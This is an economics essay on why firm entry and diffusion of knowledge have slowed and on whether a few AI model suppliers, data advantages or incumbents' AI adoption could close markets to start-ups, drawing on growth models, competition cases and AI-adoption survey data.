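The reason knowledge would have stopped spreading is less clear. Akcigit and Ates point to patents. The top 1 per cent of patent holders own a growing share of them and may use them to build patent thickets that block rivals. The Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) presents this case to policymakers and treats patents as an important measure of how innovative firms are. Proprietary software is another possible cause. Firms rarely patent it, so rivals cannot read how it works, and its wider use could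 slow the diffusion of knowledge even if no company misused a patent. The diffusion and software explanations would then partly overlap.

### Fewer new workers for new firms to hire

The best-tested explanation for the fall in firm entry is slower growth in the labour force, not technology. In *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2019) explain that existing firms would hire all the extra workers in a growing labour force only if wages fell. But any fall in wages makes it profitable to start new firms, which absorb the workers instead. When the labour force grows more slowly, the economy needs fewer new firms.

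If η (eta) is the growth rate of the labour supply and x the share of firms that close each year, then in the long run

start-up rate = (η + x) / (1 + η)

Suppose 10 per cent of firms close each year. With labour force growth of 3 per cent, roughly the American rate in 1979, the start-up rate is 12.6 per cent. With growth of 1 per cent, the rate in 2007, it is 10.9 per cent. Young firms are more likely to close than old ones, so a drop in start-ups also lowers the closure rate. If that rate falls to 9 per cent, the start-up rate drops to 9.9 per cent. The actual start-up rate fell from about 13 to 10 per cent between those years.

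That calculation assumes the mix of young and old firms has fully adjusted, which takes decades. When Karahan and colleagues followed the adjustment year by year, labour force growth explained roughly 60 per cent of the decline up to 2007. The published version, *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (2024), puts the share at roughly half. Growth in the working-age population alone explains about a third. This lower figure is safer because births decades earlier largely fixed the number of working-age adults, whereas the decision to look for a job can depend on business conditions.

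Other evidence is also consistent with slower growth in labour supply having reduced the start-up rate. New firms have had about six employees on average since 1979, and firms of a given age survive and grow much as they used to, which would be surprising if incumbents had begun to drive out new firms. Karahan and colleagues also compared American states, using birth rates from twenty years earlier to predict labour supply. The start-up rate grew faster in states where labour supply did, by nearly the amount their model predicts.

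Demographics may also explain part of the rise of large firms. *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics* (Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania, 2022) finds that the ageing of firms accounts for the growing share of workers in large ones, since older firms tend to be larger. *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics* (Peters and Walsh, 2026) derives greater market power and slower economic growth from lower population growth. In an earlier version of that paper, however, the effect on markups was modest, and lower population growth initially raised economic growth.

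Slower labour force growth does not explain when leading firms became easier or harder to displace. According to Hopenhayn, labour force growth fell in every decade after the 1970s, from 2.59 per cent a year in that decade to 0.32 per cent in the 2010s. Yet leading firms became easier to displace in the 1980s and 1990s and harder to displace afterwards. A steady decline in labour force growth also does not explain a ten-year burst of productivity. Most plausibly, demographics caused much of the fall in the entry of new firms, while something that changed around 2000, probably software, protected the leading firms.

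### Disputed facts

*No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), disputes both the diffusion account and the trends behind it. ITIF is a Washington think tank that opposes breaking up large companies. It argues that studies showing rising concentration use broad industry categories that group together firms that do not compete, such as furniture shops and appliance shops. In 851 narrowly defined industries, the average share of the four largest firms rose only from 34.3 per cent in 2002 to 35.3 per cent in 2017, and the industries that had been most concentrated became less so.

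This is a good reason to doubt that most American markets have turned into monopolies, but it is not evidence against the fall in displacement. The top four firms' share of an industry can stay at 35 per cent for fifteen years whether or not they are the same four firms. ITIF accepts that laggards have become less likely to replace leaders, and attributes this to the leaders' investment in software, research and other intangibles. De Ridder's explanation also starts with intangibles, but the two disagree about whether the fall in displacement does any harm. ITIF argues that customers get better and cheaper products from efficient leaders. In De Ridder's model they do too, but the harm comes later, because some improvements never reach the market.

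ITIF also cites rising research spending as evidence that innovation is healthy, but this is weak evidence if research can increase while growth slows, as happened in the United States after 2005. It also cites a study of 60,000 Spanish firms in which laggards invested in new technology to catch up, which weakens the claim that laggards give up.

The criticism that the diffusion model shows correlation and not causation applies more widely. Akcigit and Ates, De Ridder, and Aghion and colleagues all fit a model to trends and then change one feature at a time. This shows that a mechanism could have produced the trends, and roughly how large it would have to be, but several quite different mechanisms could also have produced them.

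The evidence on markups is weaker still. Calculating a markup requires the cost of producing an extra unit, which companies do not report, so estimates vary. Peters gives a rise of 40 points since 1980 and De Ridder one of 27. ITIF notes that domestic profits outside finance rose only from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent of GDP between 1990 and 2019, which is hard to square with a huge increase in pricing power. The software explanation does not depend on how much markups rose. When De Ridder holds them constant, growth falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.3, although research spending then also falls, contrary to the data. High markups are also a poor sign of entrenchment, since Bessen and colleagues found that they are associated with more displacement of leading firms.

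A different challenge comes from patents. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counts patents that combine two types of technology for the first time, much like Schumpeter's "new combinations". One was Nike's 2006 application for a wireless device in shoes and shirts. Very large firms' share of these novel patents fell from 1980 until about 2000, then recovered, and by the mid-2010s was higher than at any time since 1980. The total number of novel patent applications more than doubled between 2005 and 2016.

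After 2001, the large firms' novel patents also led to more follow-on patents than those of smaller firms, and other companies filed as large a share of those follow-ons as before. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that leading firms stop inventing and keep their knowledge to themselves. Braguinsky and colleagues suggest that large cash reserves helped, because such research is risky. 42 per cent of novel patents had no follow-on within five years.

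But the finding is compatible with the fall in displacement, because a very large firm that keeps inventing may be improving its own products or entering new fields without any other firm replacing it. Patents also cover little of the proprietary software that Bessen and De Ridder write about.

### What carries over to AI

Like the earlier software, a foundation model (a large AI model trained once and then adapted to many uses) is expensive to build and cheap to reuse, which favours the closure account. But small firms can rent foundation models, whereas Walmart did not sell its inventory system to local shops. A start-up can pay by the query to use the same model as its largest competitor. Its bill grows with its sales, so it does not need a large firm's revenue to cover the cost.

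De Ridder's model shows how much this could matter. The harm comes from the small number of new firms that use software well, and it disappears when enough of them do. In the American version of the model, the long-run shift has these effects on welfare, expressed as a permanent change in consumption:

| Share of new firms with cheap intangibles | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| 8% (the estimate for the United States) | −8.9% |
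| 10% | −7.5% |
| 25% | +2.0% |
| 50% | +20.1% |

If renting AI gives half of all new firms the advantage that 8 per cent had before, entry and growth would rise above their old levels.

Access to a tool does not guarantee skill in using it, however. De Ridder cites research finding that European workplaces gained more from information technology when American companies owned them, and that they improved after an American company bought them. Any company could buy the technology, but the American owners managed it better. Access to data can be just as unequal. Bessen argues that financial start-ups failed to disrupt banking partly because the large banks made it hard for customers to transfer their data. A start-up that rents an AI model would face the same obstacle.

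Speech recognition gave an early warning within AI, because the specialist firm Nuance had the innovation first but could not match the spending of Apple and Amazon. Schweizer Monat recounts that Nuance supplied the engine for Apple's Siri until Apple developed its own systems, while Amazon put over 10,000 engineers to work on its Alexa products.

In the model by Aghion and colleagues, growth ends up lower even though overhead costs fall equally for all firms, because the most efficient firms gain the most from running more product lines. If AI mainly helps large companies coordinate, by handling reports, contracts and customer service across dozens of markets, it would continue this pattern even if small firms had the same access to it. The outcome should be better if AI mainly helps weaker firms become as efficient as strong ones, since a wider efficiency gap produced the larger slowdown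 in the model.

Under the diffusion explanation, AI would break with the earlier slowdown if it helped followers learn leaders' methods, but would continue it if leaders responded by hiding those methods in private systems. Under the demographic explanation, slow labour force growth will keep holding down the entry of firms with employees, because AI does not add people of working age. AI could offset this if it made smaller firms viable, because the same workforce would then support more of them. But the formula assumes a steady number of firms per worker, so it cannot be used to estimate how far AI might change that number.

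Early data will not easily separate these possibilities, because both software models begin with a boom. In De Ridder's model, even the entry rate rises at first. It jumps if the new technology arrives all at once, and rises by 0.7 points over three years if it arrives gradually. A few good years of productivity growth, or the rise in business applications since 2020, would therefore be compatible with markets later closing to new firms. The better test is whether ordinary newcomers still win customers after the heaviest users of AI have established themselves.

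Renting also shifts the fixed cost to the companies that train the models. A start-up no longer has to match its rival's software budget, but it depends on the few companies that can afford the training.

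## Whether a few suppliers of AI can close markets to new firms

If start-ups everywhere rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies may be able to decide which start-ups survive. Aghion raised this concern at the Stockholm School of Economics in December 2025, warning that AI could hold back growth because he expected a monopoly over it to keep new firms out. He was hopeful as long as governments provided competition, education and "flexicurity", a Danish mixture of easy hiring and firing with generous unemployment benefits and retraining. He was blunter in a London lecture in early 2026, saying "We have a competition problem in AI", according to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026).

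Aghion gave the conclusion without every step. Spelled out, the closure argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, have such large fixed costs that few firms can make them.
2. Those firms, or the cloud companies they work with, also compete in the markets that use AI.
3. They can set prices, access or data terms that deter entrants from those markets.
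4. Deterred entry lowers growth.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and some can be true to a degree too slight to harm new firms. For example, three makers of frontier models would count as "few", but a start-up that can choose among three competing sellers is much better off than one with only one seller.

### What a frontier model costs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Pre-training, which gives the model its general abilities, is a large fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. Running the finished model costs little per answer.

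The cost of pre-training produces economies of scale, because a company with more customers can spread it over more sales. It also produces economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, check computer code and plan a holiday. A company that already owns such a model can therefore enter another market for little more than the cost of fine-tuning.

When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing power for leading models had grown about threefold a year for fifteen years. At that rate, spending of $130 million in 2023 would reach nearly $4 billion in 2026 and about $1 trillion in 2031.

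The number of AI makers the market can support depends on whether sales grow as fast as the cost of keeping up with the frontier. Suppose that customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that keeping up costs each maker $10 billion a year. Three makers can then break even. If both amounts double every year, the market can continue to support three. If the $30 billion doubles each year while the $10 billion triples, it can support two makers after one year and only one after two. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, but they do not claim to know whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

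In *The AI Regime*, a working paper from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Moggi (2026) argues that AI is concentrated in a few firms because of the direction the technology has taken. Developers have found that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters, so they seek improvements by scaling up. Scaling works only if a developer expands all three together, so ten firms with a tenth of the budget each cannot match one firm with all of it. A better model then attracts the users, data and capital needed for the next round of scaling. Moggi expects concentration to last unless these scaling relationships weaken or governments change who has access to computing power and data.

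Moggi supports this mostly by pointing to general features of the technology and the firms now in the market, and does not estimate how much of a developer's success comes from scale. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the biggest spender makes the best model.

### Newcomers at the frontier

OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Google already owned DeepMind by then, made its own AI chips from early on, and employed the researchers who designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Google had most of the advantages on Moggi's list and still lost the lead. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch's index of model capabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic's next model passed GPT-6 Astra in November.

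xAI also entered the market. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in third place on a popular ranking. Korinek and Vipra conclude that anyone willing to spend enough can contest the market. Very few people can spend enough, so the first premise still holds, but the few firms at the top may not stay there for long.

Early leads have also been short-lived. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and in blind comparisons people preferred the top model's answers to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

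Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, limit prices further. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and had started late. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched GPT-4 for a tenth of the training cost. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. A closed supplier can therefore charge a high price for its newest abilities only for a short time.

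Today's fierce competition among AI suppliers could still give way to monopoly, as it did in many digital platform markets. Korinek and Vipra note that rival platforms often lost money for years, until the losses became unsustainable and one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits. In 2024, many observers thought that AI prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as would be expected early in this process.

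Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, doubt that AI will repeat this history. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a chatbot doesn't become more useful to one person when others use it. Search engines improved with every query, but AI developers find it harder to use conversations to improve their models. And because every answer costs money to produce, AI companies charge for their services, so a new firm can compete by charging less. Asoni and colleagues warn that the first two differences could disappear if AI products come to depend on each user's own data or become part of two-sided platforms.

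Three of these four economists have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, and the fourth later joined an Anthropic advisory council. Korinek and Vipra are more worried about concentration but agree that network effects are much smaller in AI than on platforms. They add that users are slow to switch, which helps whoever is ahead.

Their most serious worry, which has no equivalent among the older platforms, is that the leading laboratory's best model could help its staff build the next one, so that the leader improves faster than its rivals and pulls further and further ahead. So far, the lead has changed hands instead. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. The blogger suspects that Anthropic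 was benefiting from a training method OpenAI had used earlier, not mainly from AI help with research.

The feedback loop could still strengthen, particularly now that laboratories guard what they learn. Most shared their findings on model design quite freely until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the diffusion account of the earlier slowdown, followers fell behind because they learned less from leaders, and secrecy of this kind also limits what followers can learn.

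### How much computing power a challenger needs

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave figures that suggest a weaker link between spending and success. They appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

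An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million, close to the estimate for Gemini Ultra three years earlier. If spending had followed its old trend, the cost would have been nearly $4 billion.

Models have also improved a great deal without better pre-training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

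But Kaplan's figure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest may well have used more. Training costs of this kind also usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Someone has to discover the better algorithms too, and Kaplan still ranks computing power at or near the top of the resources AI research needs. So part of the fixed cost has moved from training the model to finding out how to train it, and a newcomer who doesn't know Anthropic's methods cannot count on training as cheaply.

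However, followers catch up cheaply. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the computing power needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. An earlier study, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about 3. If MIRI's range still applies, a challenger could match a $140 million model a year later for $2 million to $9 million.

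The smallest challengers may gain less from this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes most of the apparent progress in pre-training to a handful of such techniques. But MIRI based its estimate on models that followers had built, so the estimate already reflects the scale at which they worked.

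The first premise therefore holds for the best models but much less for those a year behind, which many more firms can make. Whether one of these weaker models is good enough for a start-up depends on which models its competitors use.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

The second premise, that AI suppliers also compete in the markets that use AI, is largely correct. Microsoft and Google build AI into their office software, and Google has put its Gemini model into its search engine. A start-up that sells a writing assistant may rent its model from one competitor and its servers from another.

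There are fewer alternatives further up the supply chain. In early 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics chips in data centres, though Google designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft were working on theirs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also control much of the cloud infrastructure on which other companies train and run models. Newer cloud companies are not always independent of these three. CoreWeave, for instance, depended heavily on business from Microsoft when it went public in 2025.

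The same cloud companies paid for much of the new competition in models. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, reports that in early 2025 Microsoft was receiving in return a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, access to its intellectual property, more than $1 billion a year in cloud spending, and the exclusive right to host the service through which developers use OpenAI's models. By then OpenAI could also buy computing power from other companies.

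The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence of an open market than it appears, because they overtook Google's models partly with money from Google and other large technology companies, which profit when the newcomers succeed. The newcomers have also tried to limit competition. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its new investors, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals.

AI Now argues that the cloud companies win whatever happens to the price of AI. They control the supply of computing power if it stays scarce, and they still own the software through which most people will use AI models if those become cheap. On the day in January 2025 when DeepSeek's model shook the stock market, Nvidia lost nearly 17 per cent of its value, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. That is what one would expect if investors thought that cheap models favour the owners of popular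 products, though a single day of trading proves little.

In *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races, & the Mirage of Silicon Valley*, the economist Brad DeLong expects those owners to give away AI services, paid for out of monopoly profits, until challengers run out of money. Microsoft did this to the browser company Netscape in the 1990s by distributing Internet Explorer for free. The commentator Charles Ferguson, whom DeLong quotes, predicted the reverse, because he thought products designed around AI from the start would beat old ones with an AI assistant attached.

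Free AI would ruin a start-up that sells a chatbot, but it would help one that sells insurance and needs a chatbot to answer customers. DeLong's argument is about companies that sell AI, while most of the economy consists of companies that would use AI to sell something else.

### Rivalry among model makers and openness downstream

Markets that use AI models can be open to new firms even when few companies make the models, and they can be closed even when many do. Nvidia had a near-monopoly on AI chips in 2023 and 2024 and supplied all the leading model makers, yet new model makers kept appearing because Nvidia gained by selling to everybody. Similarly, a town's markets can stay open when a single company supplies all its electricity, if that company has to charge similar customers the same price.

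The opposite case is just as possible. Five model makers could compete fiercely while start-ups can reach customers only through a phone, a search engine or a messaging app whose owner has its own AI product. A start-up could then rent any of the five models cheaply and still sell nothing. Bessen describes a similar case involving data instead of distribution, in which large banks made it hard for customers to transfer their data to financial start-ups.

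A supplier also needs a motive to keep a start-up out, because companies that sell an input usually earn more when their customers sell more. Korinek and Vipra note that a company which makes both the input and the final product may even charge the public less, since it adds one markup instead of two. Exclusion is profitable mainly when the start-up threatens something the supplier already sells, and it works only if the start-up cannot get the input elsewhere.

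Firms that could not get an AI model from one supplier have usually been able to get one from another. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. Within two years, those competitors could choose among sixteen other laboratories with models better than GPT-4. Asoni and colleagues surveyed business leaders and found that companies were using several AI providers at once, probably because earlier technologies had taught them to avoid depending on one. A start-up that also uses several providers can switch if one raises prices or cuts off access.

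This makes the third premise, that suppliers can deter entrants through prices, access or data terms, the weakest of the four at present. It is plausible for distribution and customer data, which a start-up may have only one way to get, but not for models, as long as several companies sell close substitutes and others give away models that are only slightly worse. A supplier could still buy a troublesome start-up, but so could any other rich company.

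Competition authorities have so far acted mostly on distribution. They have studied the partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories at length but have done little to change them. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such deals could restrict other developers' access to computing power and engineers, raise the cost of changing cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. In March 2025 the British competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

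Courts and authorities went further where AI companies reached the public through an established product. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep Chrome. In December 2025 the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

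Korinek and Vipra discuss broader remedies. Rules against discrimination, like those for electricity companies, would stop a model maker from favouring its own products or charging similar customers different prices. Common technical standards would make it easier to switch between models. Compulsory data sharing would help newcomers but would conflict with European privacy law, which restricts the transfer of data between firms. Compulsory publication of research would let followers catch up sooner but would reduce the reward for doing the research. Since start-ups are safest when they can change supplier, common standards and close scrutiny of deals between laboratories and cloud companies look more useful for now than price controls.

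### If laboratories keep their strongest models

Renting protects start-ups only if suppliers keep renting out their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. One suggestion was to sell products based on the models, for business, science and mathematics, but not access to the models themselves.

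Neither company set out such a policy in its reply to Mills. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if this harmed its own interests.

If the laboratories took this course, the third premise would become much stronger. A laboratory that sells only finished products competes with start-ups in the same field instead of supplying them. A start-up using last year's AI model would be like the challenger in De Ridder's economic model, whose better product loses to a rival with lower costs. Entrants would lose access even without collusion if each laboratory separately decided that its best model was too dangerous to sell.

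Korinek and Vipra suggest the usual remedy, which is to ensure that outsiders quickly get access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools, but they add that safety may limit this. The remedy would be difficult to apply because a regulator could hardly order a company to release a model that its own staff could not control.

Withholding models would also slow some of the followers. Many people in the industry believe that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Outsiders cannot distill a model that a laboratory never releases. They also cannot measure how far behind it they are, so the lag of some months between open-weight and public closed models understates the gap to the strongest models.

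On the other hand, a laboratory that withholds a model gives up the income from renting it, and a rival that is less cautious or more in need of cash then has a reason to release its own. Laboratories behind the leader also keep improving, with or without distillation, so entrants would probably still get similar abilities, but later. The delay would do the most damage in fields where a product that fails with one generation of models works with the next.

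The limits that Kaplan was responding to could shorten the delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories stop at agreed levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If this kept internal models close to released ones, start-ups would benefit, but laboratories that stopped at the same level would no longer compete to exceed it.

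### What deterred entry would cost

The Aghion-Howitt model supports the last premise, that deterred entry lowers growth, and it can also show how much an AI supplier would have to charge to do serious harm. In the earlier example, AI doubled the productivity of research, λ, and raised growth from 1.9 to 4.2 per cent a year. Suppose now that innovators must hand over a share τ (tau) of their profit to the company that supplies the AI. The mark-up that rewards them falls from b to (1 − τ)b, and the amount of research becomes

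z = ((1 − τ)bγL − r/λ) / (1 + (1 − τ)bγ)

With the same numbers as before, if the supplier takes a 20 per cent share, growth falls to 3.4 per cent, still well above the 1.9 per cent without AI. The supplier would have to take 52 per cent to cancel the whole gain, and about 91 per cent to stop research altogether. Expensive AI therefore threatens growth much less than lack of access does. A start-up that every supplier refuses can still do research at the old productivity, but it must compete with firms that work twice as fast.

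The calculation ignores the cost of creating the AI, which the fees pay for. A supplier that could never charge more than its running costs would have no commercial reason to train the next model. Lower fees help the innovators who use today's AI but may leave them with worse AI later. The calculation also leaves out any innovations by the suppliers themselves, which could make up for some of those they prevent.

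The harm to growth also depends on which entrants stay away. The economy loses little when an entrant with an only slightly better product stays away. But a supplier protecting its own products has the most reason to keep out entrants with much better ones, and those entrants contribute most to growth.

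## Whether established firms can use AI and acquisitions to hold their position

An eighty-year-old insurer can rent the same AI models as one founded last spring. If the older firm gains more from them, the reason must be something else it owns.

An established car insurer has records showing which kinds of drivers crash and which claims turn out to be fraudulent. It can afford to retrain staff and to run old procedures alongside new ones until the new ones work. It also already has customers. An accounting-software company with a million subscribers can add an AI assistant in an overnight update, while a start-up with a better assistant has to win its users one at a time.

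But an old firm also has more to rearrange. According to McElheran and colleagues (2025), large incumbents benefit from economies of scale and better-developed organisation, but changing how they work costs them more than it costs an adaptable entrant. In their data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, firms that adopted industrial AI lost productivity at first, and older businesses bore most of the losses.

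### The data feedback loop

Data could give incumbents a more lasting advantage than money or customers. A firm with many users collects more data and uses it to improve its product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. If this loop works, a challenger with equally good engineers falls further behind every year.

The loop stops working if extra data no longer improve the product much. Suppose 5 per cent of a certain kind of customer make an insurance claim each year. An insurer with records of 1,000 such customers will typically misestimate that rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and one with 100,000 by about 0.07. Another hundredfold increase in records can reduce the error by no more than that remaining 0.07 points. A large insurer can still use its extra records to distinguish more kinds of customer, so the advantage lasts longest where cases vary widely and rare ones matter.

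Customers must also care enough about the improvement to choose a supplier because of it, and the firm must collect new data at least as fast as its old data go out of date. It must also be able to use the data, and large firms are well ahead in this. In 2025, 69 per cent of large firms in the EU used software for analysing business data, compared with 11 per cent of small ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*.

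The loop also fails if a challenger can offer an equally good product without the data, and general AI models have made this more common. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg trained a language model, BloombergGPT, partly on a huge archive of financial documents that it had collected over decades. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Li and colleagues, found that GPT-4, which any start-up could rent, did better than BloombergGPT on several of the same tests, although specialised models stayed ahead on others.

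A general model replaces data that teach a skill, such as reading a financial report, but not facts about particular customers, such as whether a borrower repaid the last loan. Those facts may even become more valuable, because a firm can now give them to a capable model without training its own. So incumbents in lending, insurance or medicine probably keep more of their data advantage than those in translation or document review.

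### AI investment and firm growth before ChatGPT

In the decade before ChatGPT, AI seems to have favoured established firms. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied about a thousand listed American firms outside the technology sector. They measured each firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees who had AI skills. They identified those skills from 180 million job advertisements, then searched for them in a database of employees' job histories.

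They compared each firm's change in this share from 2010 to 2018 with its growth over the same years, allowing for its industry and its initial size, age, cash and location. When the rise in the share was larger by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between firms), sales grew by 19.5 per cent more, employment by 18.1 per cent more and market value by 22.3 per cent more.

Firms that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales rose only two or three years afterwards. This is evidence against the explanation that growing firms simply hire more of everybody, including AI specialists. Some firms had also long recruited from universities that were strong in AI research before businesses wanted it, and they found specialists more easily when demand rose sharply. Babina and colleagues estimated the effect on sales using only the differences in AI investment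 that came from these links. Their estimate, 32 per cent, is larger than the first figure but too imprecise to distinguish from it.

The extra growth in sales was about 20 per cent for the largest third of firms, 18 per cent for the middle third and zero for the smallest third. AI therefore favoured large firms, but mid-sized firms gained almost as much, and leaving out the largest 5 per cent of firms barely changed the overall result. Even the smallest third were listed companies, so the study doesn't show how start-ups fared.

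Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment was associated with a 1.4 percentage point increase in the top firm's share of listed firms' sales, which is small and only weakly significant. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the increase. Listed firms' total sales in those industries also rose by 17 per cent, so at least some of the leaders' growth came from outside the group of listed firms, and they may have taken customers from unlisted ones. In census data that include unlisted firms, industry sales rose by less and concentration by more.

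The firms grew by bringing out new products. They registered about 13 per cent more trademarks and 23 per cent more product patents, but their costs and productivity did not improve relative to sales. This fits Schumpeter's picture of the large innovating company. The study does not trace whose products the new ones replaced, and the top firm in 2018 was not necessarily the top firm in 2010. The study is therefore evidence that AI helped incumbents grow, but only indirect evidence that it protected them.

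The result may not hold today. Using AI in 2015 usually meant hiring scarce specialists and training a model on the firm's own data, and large firms could do both more easily. A firm that rents a foundation model needs fewer specialists and may need no training data. Babina and colleagues argue that the remaining advantage depends on who owns the data. They cite evidence that new financial firms enter more readily when customers control their own data than when banks control it.

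### Which firms use AI now

Large firms still use AI more, but in the United States the pattern is not a simple slope. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous fortnight. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
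|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to 19 employees. They also caught up quickly, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant increase between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees. It put the rate for firms with four or fewer below 20 per cent. The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out people who work alone, such as a bookkeeper using an AI system. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10 per cent of the businesses surveyed respond, and those that do may not be typical.

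A "yes" to whether a firm uses AI is also weaker evidence of intensive use when the firm is large, because a large firm has more departments that might use it. If every department had a 5 per cent chance of using AI, a firm with one department would answer yes 5 per cent of the time and a firm with ten departments 40 per cent of the time, although neither used AI more intensively. Most users are still at an early stage, with 57 per cent using AI in three business functions or fewer.

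The gap in AI use between large and small firms is wider in Europe. In Latvia, 62.9 per cent of large firms, 28.8 per cent of medium-sized firms and 15.3 per cent of small firms used AI in 2026, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Ireland's CSO reported 57.7 per cent for large firms, 28.6 for medium-sized firms and 17.2 for small firms in 2025. A large Latvian firm was about four times as likely to use AI as a small one, while the largest American firms were not quite twice as likely as those with 10 to 49 employees. The surveys ask different questions, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that small firms are further behind large ones in Europe than in the United States. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found smaller firms lagging in every country studied.

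Adoption is nevertheless rising fast. Among German firms with at least ten employees, it went from 26 to 37 per cent in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). If nearly all firms end up using AI, differences in how they use it will matter more than today's gap in adoption.

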